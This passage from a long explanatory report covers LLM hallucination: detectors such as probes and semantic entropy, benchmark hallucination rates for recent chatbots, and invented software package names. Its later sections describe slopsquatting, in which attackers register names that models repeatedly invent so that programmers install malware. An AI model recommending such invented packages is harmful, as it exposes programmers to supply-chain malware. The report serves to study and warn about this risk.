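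In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) examined what such a push changes. In Qwen3-1.7B, the push could make every reply open like a refusal, but only about a third went on to abstain. Forcing the opening words alone led to abstention at the same rate. The opposite push turned most abstentions into false answers but left correct answers intact. The push evidently changed how the reply began, but not the facts behind it.

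Kazei also checked whether classifiers of this kind learn from the model or only from the question. For example, the text alone shows that a question mentioning 2026 is probably beyond a model trained in 2025. For Qwen3-1.7B, the internal numbers predicted correct answers at most about 3 percentage points better than the question's wording and category did, which is within the noise. For Llama 3.2 3B, the advantage was 21 to 25 points on two sets of trivia questions. Kazei notes that Meta had trained Llama 3 to abstain on questions it had answered confidently and wrongly, which may have strengthened the signal. A classifier's high accuracy alone is therefore weak evidence that a model has information about its own knowledge.

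Even a real internal signal may reflect whether the model is recalling an association from training, rather than whether its answer is true. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Barack Obama, whose name often appears near "Chicago" in training text. This association can lead a model to state correctly that he worked there or falsely that he was born there, and the internal process is much the same in both cases. A model that gives a birthplace for the little-known Brenda Johnston has no such association to draw on.

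Cheang and colleagues measured how much wrong answers depended on the name in the question by blocking the flow of information from the name. For Llama 3 8B, existing detectors scored 0.86 to 0.93 on wrong answers that depended little on the name, but only 0.48 to 0.69 on those that depended strongly on it. Training the model to abstain was also much less effective for the strongly dependent answers, with abstention rates of 33 percent instead of 82. These made up only 16 percent of all wrong answers, but 29 percent of those about the most popular subjects. This fits the Karpathy case, where Claude had many associations with the name.

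*Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* (2025) found some evidence of a finer signal. It reports that a model's internal numbers differ between facts it is about to recall correctly and facts it is about to get wrong, even when the names are familiar. This signal could catch an error like the one in the Karpathy example, but the results from Cheang and colleagues suggest it will miss many others.

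### Semantic entropy

A detector can also ignore the model's internals and compare several of its answers. Farquhar and colleagues sample ten answers to the same question and group them by meaning. Two answers go in the same group if each implies the other, which a second language model checks. The spread over the groups is the semantic entropy:

SE = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

Each p is a group's share of the total probability. When the probabilities are unavailable, the group's share of the ten answers works about as well. If nine answers mean the same thing and one differs, the entropy is −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or 0.33. Groups of four, three, two and one give 1.28, and ten answers with ten different meanings give the maximum of 2.30.

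| Sizes of the groups | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0 |
| 9, 1 | 0.33 |
| 5, 5 | 0.69 |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 1.28 |
| ten groups of 1 | 2.30 |

Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for asking the model whether its answer was true, as Kadavath and colleagues had done, and 0.691 for entropy without grouping. But the software can group answers incorrectly. In one example, it put "1 October 1998" and "1998" into different groups, although either answered the question.

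The measure cannot detect a falsehood that the model repeats every time. Ten identical wrong answers form one group with a share of 1, and since ln 1 is zero, the entropy is zero, as it would be for ten identical right answers. Taking more samples does not help. A false birthplace for Obama could easily pass this test, as could an invented package name that recurs in every run. Sampling at a low temperature creates the same problem by making the answers more alike.

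*Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) gives an example from a test of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Each model received two sources that contradicted each other, so it should have abstained. A filter blocked answers that varied between samples or rewordings, or that had little overlap with the sources. It let through a wrongly confident answer on 70 percent of these questions, because the models consistently answered from one source. The percentage is rough because there were only ten such questions.

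Semantic entropy also did badly in the study of the commit-abstain circuit, with an average AUROC of 0.53 across the three benchmarks. One likely reason is that a model's responses vary as little when it correctly abstains ten times as when it gives the same answer ten times.

### The best detectors of 2025 and 2026

Sampling ten answers is slow, and a long answer may contain dozens of claims to check. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) built a detector that works while the model is writing. They had Claude search the web to label names, dates and citations in long answers as supported or not. They used these labels to train probes, small classifiers that score each token using the model's internal numbers. Claude's labels were imperfect. In a check with planted errors, Claude found 81 percent of the errors and wrongly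 flagged 16 percent of the unchanged items.

A probe trained on one model also worked on text from other models, usually with a loss of only 0.02 to 0.04 in AUROC. *Grounding Probes* (2026) uses only a second model, which reads a finished answer together with the documents it should be based on. These detectors may therefore work partly by judging the text, as a well-informed reader would, so their success does not prove that the model that wrote the answer had information about its own errors. The highest scores come from *MultiHaluDet* (2026), which tracks how the internal numbers change through the network.

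| Detector | Test | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, Farquhar and colleagues | Short questions, 30 combinations | 0.79 |
| Semantic entropy, adapted by Obeso and colleagues | Long answers, Llama 3.3 70B | 0.71 |
| Best probe, Obeso and colleagues | Long answers, Llama 3.3 70B | 0.90 |
| Same probe | Trivia questions, Llama 3.3 70B | 0.98 |
| Circuit classifier, Nguyen and colleagues | Unanswerable questions, ten models | 0.86 |
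| Second model, *Grounding Probes* | Answers based on documents | 0.88–0.89, or 0.92 for a blended version |
| *MultiHaluDet* | HaluEval benchmark, two 7B models | 0.98–0.99 |

The scores come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the methods. They can also sound better than they are. On long answers, the best probe found 72 percent of invented items at a setting that wrongly flagged 10 percent of real ones. In an answer with 100 names and dates, ten of them invented, the probe would catch about seven of the invented ones and also flag nine real ones, so more than half of its warnings would be false.

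Obeso and colleagues also tried using probe scores to make Llama 3.3 70B abstain. Without the probe, it attempted about 80 percent of SimpleQA questions and got fewer than 30 percent of those right. A stricter threshold made the remaining answers more reliable, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also eliminated about half of the correct answers. They judged this loss too large for practical use.

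## How often chatbots hallucinate: measurements from 2021 to 2026

Published hallucination rates for recent chatbots range from under 1 percent to over 90 percent. Most of this spread comes from which questions the testers ask and what they count.

A model's measured hallucination rate depends on whether errors are counted per claim or per answer. In OpenAI's results for GPT-5.2 Thinking, a model from late 2025, 0.8 percent of claims were wrong, but 5.8 percent of answers contained at least one major error, according to Aigazine. Both figures come from the same test, in which another AI model with web access checked answers to thousands of prompts that resembled real ChatGPT conversations. An answer is more likely to contain an error than a single claim is, because it usually makes several claims. If each claim had an independent 0.8 percent chance of being wrong, an answer with seven claims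 would have a 5.5 percent chance of containing an error.

### TruthfulQA and SimpleQA

In 2021, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a common misconception. One question is what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, and the popular false answer is that you get arthritis. The best model, a version of GPT-3, was truthful on 58 percent of the questions, compared with 94 percent for people. The largest models generally did worst, probably because they had learned the misconceptions more thoroughly. The test therefore mainly measures whether a model repeats popular errors. "I have no comment" also counts as truthful, so a model that always abstained would get a perfect score for truthfulness. The researchers therefore also measured how many answers were informative.

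SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI released in 2024, measures something closer to the usual meaning of hallucination. OpenAI included most of the questions only if they had made GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 hallucinate. GPT-4o then got 38 percent of the questions right and 61 percent wrong. Because OpenAI had selected for hard questions, the 61 percent is not an estimate of how often GPT-4o was wrong in ordinary use.

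### GPT-5.5 on AA-Omniscience

Many of the rates people quoted in 2026 come from AA-Omniscience, a benchmark by the testing company Artificial Analysis. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). A language model wrote the questions from authoritative sources. The tested models must answer without a search tool or documents, and another model grades each reply as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted.

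When the benchmark came out in November 2025, all but three of the models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Five months later, GPT-5.5 set a record with 57 percent accuracy but had a hallucination rate of 86 percent, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026).

GPT-5.5's accuracy of 57 percent and hallucination rate of 86 percent add up to more than 100 percent because they are shares of different totals. Artificial Analysis' results page, *AA-Omniscience*, defines the hallucination rate as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and abstentions. GPT-5.5 failed to give a correct answer to 43 percent of the questions, and it gave a wrong answer to 86 percent of those, or 37 percent of all the questions. This matches the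 benchmark's net score for GPT-5.5 of 20, which is the percentage of right answers (57) minus the percentage of wrong ones (37).

Live in the Future's *GPT-5.5 Tops Every AI Benchmark. It Also Hallucinates More Than Any Competitor* misapplies the definition by dividing 86 by 57, and concludes that the model gave 1.51 false answers for every correct one. The actual ratio is 37 to 57, or about 0.65.

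The same arithmetic works for other models. In this table, the shares of right and wrong answers for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 were calculated from their net scores and hallucination rates, and the last two figures for Claude Fable 5.2 were calculated from its accuracy and net score. Some rows do not add up to 100 percent because of rounding.

| Model | Date of results | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate |
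|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | November 2025 | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% |
| Grok 4 | November 2025 | 39% | 39% | 22% | 64% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | April 2026 | 55% | 22% | 22% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 46% | 20% | 35% | 36% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026, new questions | 79% | 12% | 9% | about 57% |

GPT-5 and Grok 4 were equally accurate, but GPT-5 was wrong on 10 percent more of the questions because it abstained less. GPT-5.5 gave fewer wrong answers than GPT-5 because it had learned many more of the facts, but its hallucination rate was higher because it still guessed at nearly all the others.

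### The newest models

By October 2026 many of the questions were too easy for the best models, so Artificial Analysis replaced the set. The new version has 3,000 questions, and most models score lower on it. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* warns against comparing scores between the two versions. The company publishes some of the new questions and keeps the rest private. Models do about equally well on both, which suggests that they have not memorised the public ones.

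Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the new version in early December, with an accuracy of 79 percent and a net score of 67, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. It therefore gave wrong answers to about 12 percent of the questions, while Opus 4.7 had given wrong answers to 20 percent of an easier set. The hallucination rate alone would make Fable 5.2 seem less reliable, because its rate was about 57 percent, compared with 36 percent for Opus 4.7.

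The hallucination rate can rise when a model improves. Fable 5.2 had about 360 wrong answers among 630 responses that were not correct, a hallucination rate of 57 percent. If it had correctly answered 30 of the questions it declined, the rate would have been 60 percent, or 360 out of 600. Its standing in Artificial Analysis' overall ranking of models would also have fallen slightly, because that ranking counts the hallucination rate as well as accuracy. The rate shows what a model does when it lacks the answer, but the share of all answers that are wrong is a better guide to how often a user will be misled.

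Two versions of Google's Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest hallucination rates on the new questions, much lower than Fable 5.2's. Both are at 4 percent, so fewer than 4 percent of all their answers were wrong. But they answer fewer questions correctly than Fable 5.2. Argon's net score is outside the top three, so it can't have got more than about 66 percent right. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a model lost three points for each wrong answer instead of one, Fable 5.2's score would drop from 67 to 43, and Argon could beat that by getting only half the questions right.

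In September 2026, Artificial Analysis gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a net score of 44 on the original questions, up from 20 for GPT-5.5. OpenAI's own figures are harder to interpret. Its launch-day announcement first gave Astra a hallucination rate of 4.2 percent. Within about three hours, the company lowered this to 2 percent and lowered the rate for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 12.2 to 9.4 percent. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it had made fixes so that the numbers would represent its best estimate of how the available models perform. Astra's rate is much lower than Sol's in both versions, so the improvement is probably real, but the exact rate deserves little trust.

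OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the launch, describes a different test. OpenAI had Astra answer ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported a factual error. Astra made substantially fewer errors than Sol and was less likely to repeat the reported error. These conversations are among the hardest for a chatbot, and OpenAI expects error rates in normal use to be much lower.

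### Larger models and reasoning models

Larger models generally store more facts. Artificial Analysis suggested that Grok 4 had the highest accuracy in November 2025 partly because of its size, which Elon Musk had put at 3 trillion parameters. But size doesn't reliably predict whether a model abstains when it lacks the answer. LFM3-1.7B, which has only 1.7 billion parameters, has the third-lowest hallucination rate on the new questions, 8 percent. A model that small can't have stored many of the answers, so it must have abstained often.

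arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026) goes further and argues that training on large amounts of factual text teaches a model always to have an answer. Its main example is DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters and a hallucination rate of 94 percent, compared with 28 percent for GLM-5.2, which is less than half the size. This is weak evidence about size, because two different companies trained these models and may have rewarded abstention differently. Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 had rates of 48 and 36 percent at the time, far below GPT-5.5's, and they are very large models too.

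The evidence on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, is also mixed. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that o3 hallucinated on 33 percent of the questions in PersonQA, its test of facts about public figures, and the smaller o4-mini on 48 percent, compared with 16 percent for the older o1. However, o3 gave more correct answers than o1 because it made more claims overall. A year later, a reasoning version of Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, at 17 percent.

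More reasoning does little to help a model answer questions about facts it never learned. Fable 5.2's accuracy was 77, 78 and 79 percent at three increasing levels of reasoning effort. GPT-6 Astra's net score was one point lower at the higher of two effort settings. How a developer rewards guessing probably matters more than model size or reasoning.

### What web search changes

AA-Omniscience tests models without web search, but many people use chatbots that search the web. Searching greatly improves accuracy on questions with a short answer that is easy to find online. OpenAI reported in March 2025 that a version of GPT-4o with search answered 90 percent of SimpleQA questions correctly, compared with 38 percent without search.

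Search also introduces new errors. The model may choose an unreliable or outdated page, misread a good one, or attribute a claim to a source that did not make it. Some tests isolate misreading by giving the model the text it needs. The HHEM leaderboard, covered in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, checks summaries of short documents for statements that the documents do not support. Live in the Future quotes a rate of 0.7 percent for the best models on basic summaries. Longer work is harder to get right. Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark gives an AI agent legal tasks with source documents, and Artificial Analysis now gives no credit for any piece of work with a material hallucination, even if the work meets every other requirement.

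A search can also fail without the user noticing. In one test in the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI gave models a task that would normally require a search but made the search tool unavailable, then counted how often the final answer failed to mention the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol left it out ten times as often as Astra. A user who assumes that an answer comes from current web pages may check it less carefully than one who knows the model could not search.

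### The EBU and BBC study of news answers

The largest study of how chatbots answer questions about current events is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put news questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Their journalists evaluated more than 3,000 answers in June and July 2025.

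The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45 percent of the answers. This figure covers several kinds of problem, though it is often quoted as an error rate. Significant sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31 percent of answers, such as a false claim that the assistant attributed to a broadcaster. Major accuracy errors appeared in 20 percent, according to *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*. That 20 percent includes outdated information as well as invented details, so it is not a hallucination rate. In one outdated answer, ChatGPT named Francis as the current pope after his death in April 2025.

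| Finding | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Any problem, including minor ones | 81% |
| At least one significant issue | 45% |
| Significant sourcing issue | 31% |
| Major accuracy error | 20% |
| Significant issue, Gemini only | 76% |
| Significant sourcing issue, Gemini only | 72% |

Gemini raised the averages considerably. The EBU and BBC report that each of the other three assistants had significant sourcing issues in fewer than 25 percent of its answers. If the four assistants gave equal numbers of answers, about 35 percent of the other three assistants' answers had a significant issue of any kind.

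The broadcasters judging the answers had a stake in the results. Chatbots compete with them for audiences, and the EBU (2025) used the results to press regulators to enforce existing laws. Journalists may also be stricter about attribution than most readers. But they know their own reporting well, so they could spot misquotations that a general fact-checker would miss, and similar problems appeared across countries and languages.

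Assistants were already showing signs of improvement. ASIS, an association for security professionals, notes that an earlier BBC study, published in February 2025, found significant issues in 51 percent of answers to questions about BBC news. The comparable figure in the later study was 37 percent. The EBU hoped to continue the research on a rolling basis. All of its published figures describe assistants from mid-2025, and the models behind them have changed several times since.

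### Everyday questions in late 2026

In a more recent test of everyday questions, staff at the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions each day for ten weeks. The subjects included voter ID and support for asylum seekers. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that many answers were reliable and that no chatbot repeated the central piece of misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. However, some chatbots presented old rules or figures as current. Several stated rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere, which could mislead someone in Scotland or Northern Ireland about their rights. Because it used only 22 questions, the study is more useful for identifying kinds of error than for estimating how common they are.

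Asking a chatbot the same question repeatedly also shows how dependable it is. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, describes Humanity's First Exam, a new Google DeepMind test that asks easy questions many times and measures the share that a model gets right every time. The best model, from one of Google's competitors, scored 92.4 percent. A model with a 99.9 percent chance of answering any question correctly would have a perfect record on only about 90 percent of questions if it were asked each one 100 times, so the top score doesn't mean that the best model gets 7.6 percent of easy questions wrong when asked once. This stricter standard suits a company that has a chatbot answer the same question for thousands of customers.

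These tests leave out much of what people do with chatbots. AA-Omniscience asks isolated questions in English that have a single correct answer. In an ordinary conversation, a user may start from a false assumption, as in Omar and colleagues' medical experiment, ask for advice about a situation that no web page describes, or build on an early mistake for an hour. People also ask chatbots to summarise private emails and contracts, and outside testers can't see those documents or the errors in the summaries. OpenAI's prompts that resemble real conversations come closer to ordinary use, but the company chose them itself and used another AI model to grade the answers.

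None of these general benchmarks separately reports how often models invent software packages or web addresses, so researchers have measured those rates with their own tests.

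## Invented software packages: from the first reports in 2023 to the count of 2026

An invented package name can do more harm than a wrong date because programmers use package names in commands that install software. The command "pip install", followed by a name, downloads whatever Python package has that name on PyPI, and the package can run its own code during installation. The command "npm install" does the same for JavaScript. If no such package exists, the programmer gets an error message and loses a few minutes.

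Anyone can make a chatbot's false claim that a package exists true by registering the name, which isn't possible with false claims about Adam Kalai's birthday or the "Varghese" decision. According to Churilov's *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), PyPI and npm accept packages from anyone with an email address, and neither reviews first uploads. Once the name is registered, a programmer who looks the package up will find it and may take that as proof that the chatbot was right.

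Long before chatbots, attackers used a similar trick called typosquatting. They register a misspelling of a popular package's name and wait for someone to make the same typo. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) notes that experts considered in 2021 whether code-writing models might recommend malicious or misspelled packages. Those experts rated the risk as low and did not discuss packages that a model had made up.

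### Lanyado's warning and the word "slopsquatting"

In *Can you trust ChatGPT's package recommendations?*, the security researcher Bar Lanyado (2023) asked ChatGPT 428 common programming questions and checked whether the packages it recommended existed. ChatGPT recommended at least one nonexistent package in response to more than 40 of the 201 questions about Node.js, a system for running JavaScript, and more than 80 of the 227 about Python. Lanyado then published a harmless package under one of the invented names, asked ChatGPT a similar question as an ordinary user might, and installed the package it recommended.

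Lanyado had also asked for more packages after each answer. This probably raised the numbers, because a model that has already named the obvious packages has fewer real ones left to suggest.

In March 2024, Lanyado's *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* reported the rates at which four models invented packages across five programming languages: 22 percent for GPT-3.5, 24 percent for GPT-4, 29 percent for a Cohere model and 64.5 percent for Google's Gemini Pro. An attacker could not have used all of these invented packages. Go has no central registry, so many of its invented packages pointed to web domains or user accounts that already belonged to someone. The registry for Microsoft's .NET reserves names that begin with "Microsoft" and certain other prefixes.

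The attack got its common name, "slopsquatting", in April 2025. According to Nesbitt (2025), in *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion*, the name came out of a conversation with Seth Larson, a developer at the Python Software Foundation, about the logs in which registries record requests for packages that do not exist. These logs show which invented names people try to install, and therefore which ones an attacker would most want to register. Nesbitt said the attack needed a good name, and Larson suggested combining "typosquatting" with "slop", a word for low-quality AI output.

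Nesbitt posted the word "slopsquatting" on the social network Mastodon, and it spread within days. Sarah Gooding (2025) explained it in an article for the security company Socket on 8 April, and the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted Nesbitt's definition on 12 April. By September it was in the title of a University of Wisconsin–Madison seminar, *Informal discussion on 'slopsquatting' and package hallucination attacks* (2025), and by December it had a Wikipedia entry. Some later papers credit the word to Spracklen and colleagues, but their study predates it.

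### The study of 576,000 code samples

That study was the subject of the Wisconsin seminar and won a best paper award at USENIX Security, a leading conference, in August 2025. Spracklen and colleagues tested 16 models: three versions of OpenAI's GPT and 13 open models. About half of their prompts were popular questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help each other. A language model wrote the rest from descriptions of popular packages, so at least one real package suited each of those tasks. Fourteen models wrote in both Python and JavaScript and two wrote only in Python, for a total of 576,000 code samples.

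The packages a program needs are hard to identify from its code. A Python program that processes images might contain the line "import PIL", but PIL is a module, a unit of code inside a package, and the package is called Pillow. Spracklen and colleagues therefore counted the names in install commands instead of import lines. These commands appeared in only 7 percent of the output. The researchers also asked each model twice for a list of packages, once with the code it had written and once with the original question. They counted a name as invented if it was missing from complete lists of PyPI and npm packages from 10 January 2024.

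The models named packages 2.23 million times, and 440,445 of these mentions, or 19.7 percent, were of packages that did not exist. The invented packages had 205,474 distinct names. On average, the GPT models invented 5.2 percent of the packages they mentioned, and the open models invented 21.7 percent. The open models were fairly small, with about 1 billion to 47 billion parameters, so the gap may be due more to size than to openness.

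Parts of the method may have raised these rates. When the researchers asked for packages that would help with the original question, they required the reply to begin with a package name, so a model could not reply that it knew of no suitable package or that the task did not need one. Such counts can also mistake Python's built-in modules, which come with the language and are not on PyPI, for inventions. Djire, Barr and colleagues measured this error on eight small open models in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026). The error raised the average rate for Python from 24.7 to 32.3 percent under ordinary settings, and by up to 9.4 percentage points with other methods of generating answers.

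One error instead lowers the measured rates, because an invented name counted as real if someone had registered it before January 2024. Spracklen and colleagues therefore describe their rates as a lower bound, but this holds only if the other errors are small.

Most of the invented Python names were not misspellings. Only 13 percent were within two single-character changes of a real package's name, and nearly half were at least six changes away. About 9 percent were the names of real JavaScript packages, which suggests that models sometimes confuse the two languages. Only 0.2 percent were the names of packages that had once existed and later disappeared. All 16 models invented more Python packages when asked about a topic or package that had become popular in the past year, presumably because their training data contained less about it.

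### How often the same name comes back

An attacker gains nothing by registering a package name that a model invents only once. Spracklen and colleagues randomly chose 500 prompts that had led to an invented package, gave each to the model ten more times, and counted how often the same name came back. It appeared in all ten runs in 43 percent of cases and in none in 39 percent.

People often quote the 43 percent without mentioning that the prompts were chosen because they had already produced an invented name. It does not mean that 43 percent of all prompts have a predictable invention. Suppose a model invents the same name every time on 10 out of 100 prompts, and invents a name one time in ten on the other 90. A single run would produce about 19 invented names, ten from the first group and nine from the second. More than half of those 19 would recur every time, although only a tenth of the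 prompts reliably produce an invention. The 43 percent still matters to attackers, because they start from names that have already turned up once.

The temperature setting may also have contributed. In the main experiment, the open models wrote code at a temperature of 0.7 but listed packages at 0.01, where a model almost always picks its most probable token. If the repeat test used the same settings, a model given an identical question would very likely have given the same list. Lanyado had earlier found less repetition. He asked each model 20 questions that had led to invented packages, repeating each question 100 times, and the repetition rates were between 14 and 24 percent.

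Neither test shows what happens when a programmer words the question differently from the attacker. But a model that invents the same name in ten runs out of ten must give that name a high probability, rather than produce it by an unlucky random draw. The models could often recognise the error when asked separately. Spracklen and colleagues asked four models whether a name belonged to a real package, and three were right more than 75 percent of the time.

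### Five newer models

Aleksandr Churilov, an independent researcher, gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026 and published corrected results that November. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek V3.2, the only open one. They produced 199,840 outputs in total, and 3.6 to 5.0 percent of the packages they mentioned were invented, depending on the model.

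In one example, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote JavaScript that loaded a real package, @opentelemetry/auto-instrumentations-node, and one that does not exist, @opentelemetry/auto. Outsiders cannot register the invented name, because npm lets only the owner of the @opentelemetry prefix publish under it.

The next table gives invented packages as a share of all package mentions, with some of the models from the earlier study for comparison.

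| Model | Study | Python | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Spracklen and colleagues | 5.76% | 8.65% |
| GPT-4 | Spracklen and colleagues | 4.05% | 5.29% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Spracklen and colleagues | 3.59% | 4.00% |
| DeepSeek 33B | Spracklen and colleagues | 16.53% | 17.12% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Churilov | 4.38% | 2.04% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Churilov | 5.13% | 1.67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Churilov | 5.64% | 2.74% |
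| DeepSeek V3.2 | Churilov | 5.51% | 2.93% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Churilov | 5.95% | 2.67% |

The large difference between DeepSeek and the commercial models has disappeared. Otherwise, only the JavaScript results improved. For Python, the five newer models did no better than OpenAI's models did two years earlier. Churilov describes the best new model as level with the best old one, GPT-4 Turbo, at 3.63 and 3.59 percent. But the 3.59 percent covers only Python, and GPT-4 Turbo's rate for both languages together was about 3.8 percent.

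The comparison is rough because the two studies counted differently. Churilov counted the names in install commands and import lines and did not ask the models for lists, so no model had to name a package for a question that did not need one. This difference may explain part of the change in JavaScript. It could also help explain why most models had a higher rate in JavaScript in the first study, while every model had a higher rate in Python in the second. Churilov suggests that Python's rate may also be higher because its package names follow less regular patterns, which gives a model more ways to build a plausible wrong one.

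Depending on the model, between 2.2 and 3.4 percent of all outputs from the five models contained an invented package, a rate that may matter more to a programmer than the rate per mention. On average, about one Python answer in 21 contained an invented package, compared with one JavaScript answer in 130. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate per mention but the lowest per output, because it declined to answer or gave no usable code for 32 percent of the prompts. About 3.1 percent of its remaining answers contained an invented package.

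### Checking the names against the live registries

These figures are about a fifth lower than those in earlier versions of Churilov's paper, which compared the models' output with lists of packages from 2025. For the new version, Churilov looked up every remaining candidate in the live registries and counted a name only if two separate methods showed it was absent, both at first and again at least 12 hours later.

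The checks took place on 7 and 8 November 2026, six months after the models had written their answers. Some packages had appeared in the meantime, so Churilov compared each package's creation date with the time of the answer. A name counted as invented if no package with that name existed when the model wrote it.

These corrections reduced the number of invented mentions for Claude Haiku 4.5 from 1,394 to 1,098. Of the 296 mentions that Churilov removed, 51 referred to packages that had existed all along but were missing from the old lists, and 44 were strings that no registry would accept as a name, for example because they contained spaces. The status of 11 was unclear, and one was a spelling variant of a real package.

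The other 189 came from correct code. The line "import cv2", for example, works for anyone who has installed opencv-python, a package for analysing images. The earlier versions counted such module names as inventions because they did not appear among the package names. Raj and Sahu (2026) built a detector for invented packages and report in *Names Can Hurt* that such mismatches caused most of its mistakes.

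Churilov kept a module name in the count if a model had also written it in an install command. This rule is sensible because a programmer who has already installed Pillow can safely run "import PIL", but "pip install PIL" looks up a package with exactly that name in the registry, whoever owns it.

### Names that all five models invented

All five models invented the same 104 package names, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm. These made up less than 5 percent of the 2,282 distinct invented names in the study but 42 percent of all mentions of invented names. An attacker who registered one of them could reach users of several companies' chatbots. In the earlier study, 81 percent of the distinct invented names appeared in only one model's output.

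Churilov suggests two causes. One is that the models learned from the same tutorials and forum posts, which often refer to a package by its module name or an informal name. A model that has seen a module name in thousands of programs may then write it in an install command. The other is that models extend a naming pattern too far. Ember, a toolkit for building websites, has modules with names such as @ember/service, which look exactly like npm package names. Ember supplies these modules only as part of its main package, but all five models treated some of them as separate packages.

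In *Slopsquatting*, a 2025 report for the security company Trend Micro, Park writes that models also join familiar word parts into package names that sound right, and take names from other programming languages. Spracklen and colleagues likewise found JavaScript names among the invented Python packages.

These explanations are plausible, but nobody has tested them by changing the training data. The names offer some support, since more than half of the 104 are one character away from a real package's name, as one would expect if the models had slightly altered names from their training data. But npm has about 4.2 million names and PyPI has 857,000, so a short invented name can also be close to a real one by chance.

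Not all of the shared names are open to attackers. Four of the 16 npm names use Ember's own prefix, and Socket judged that an outsider could register the other 12. PyPI blocks some names, but its security team has not told Churilov which of the 88 are still available. Within six months, someone had registered about 1 percent of all the invented names in the study, at least one of them with malware.

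### What the counts leave out

The five models could not search the web or check a package registry, but many programmers now use agents that can do both. Park tested such agents on ten web-development tasks, chosen from a set of 100 because models without these tools had invented the most packages on them. The agents invented about half as many. Cursor, a programming tool that Park had connected to live documentation and web search, did better still but also invented a few. Ten tasks are too few to give a reliable rate, and today's agents run on newer models.

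Churilov reused the old prompts to keep the results comparable, but this may have made the models look better than they are. The prompts have been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have trained on them, and none of the prompts ask about packages that became popular after 2023. If models still invent more names for recent topics, as they did in the first study, new prompts would probably give higher rates.

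Two of the five results are less certain than the others. Churilov ran GPT-5.4-mini at its minimal reasoning setting to save money, so the model's rate may not hold at the settings people normally use. DeepSeek's service may have switched to a newer model during or shortly after the test.

Churilov's count also includes import lines, which do not download anything by themselves. If the package is missing, the program stops with an error, and the programmer or agent still has to decide what to install. Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026), in *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, make the same point about Rust, where a package downloads only after someone lists it in a separate project file. An invented name in an import line is therefore one step further from an attack than one in an install command.

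The results for these five models do not apply to the small open models that people run on their own computers. Djire and colleagues tested eight of these, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, in four programming languages. Even after the correction for built-in modules, between 16 and 48 percent of the packages the models recommended did not exist. The rates rose by as much as 45 percentage points when the question mentioned a made-up package.

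## Malware under invented package names: what attackers have been shown to do

The names that all five models invented would suit an attacker well, but their existence does not show that any attacker has used them. To prove that slopsquatting has harmed someone, an investigator has to establish that a model invented a package's name, that an attacker then registered that name with malware, and that someone installed the package on a model's advice. The invention has to come first because, if the malware already existed, the model may have learned the name from web pages that mention it.

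The third condition is the hardest to prove, because a registry's download count doesn't show why people downloaded the package. The chat history of a programmer who was hacked, or an agent's log, could settle the question, as Schwartz's chat history did in *Mata*. Reports on the best-known campaigns include no such record.

None of the main cases meets all three conditions, although each condition holds in at least one of them.

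| Case | Did a model invent the name? | Did an attacker register it with malware? | Did anyone install it on a model's advice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| huggingface-cli, an empty test package | Yes | No | Probably, but nobody knows how often |
| react-codeshift, a harmless placeholder | Almost certainly | No | Probably, a few times |
| One npm name in Churilov's study | Yes | Yes | Unknown |
| PhantomRaven, over 200 npm packages | Not shown | Disputed | Not shown |
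| The npm campaign of August 2026 | Not shown | Yes | Not shown |
| PromptMink, a North Korean campaign | No | Yes | Yes, at least once |

### Two harmless tests

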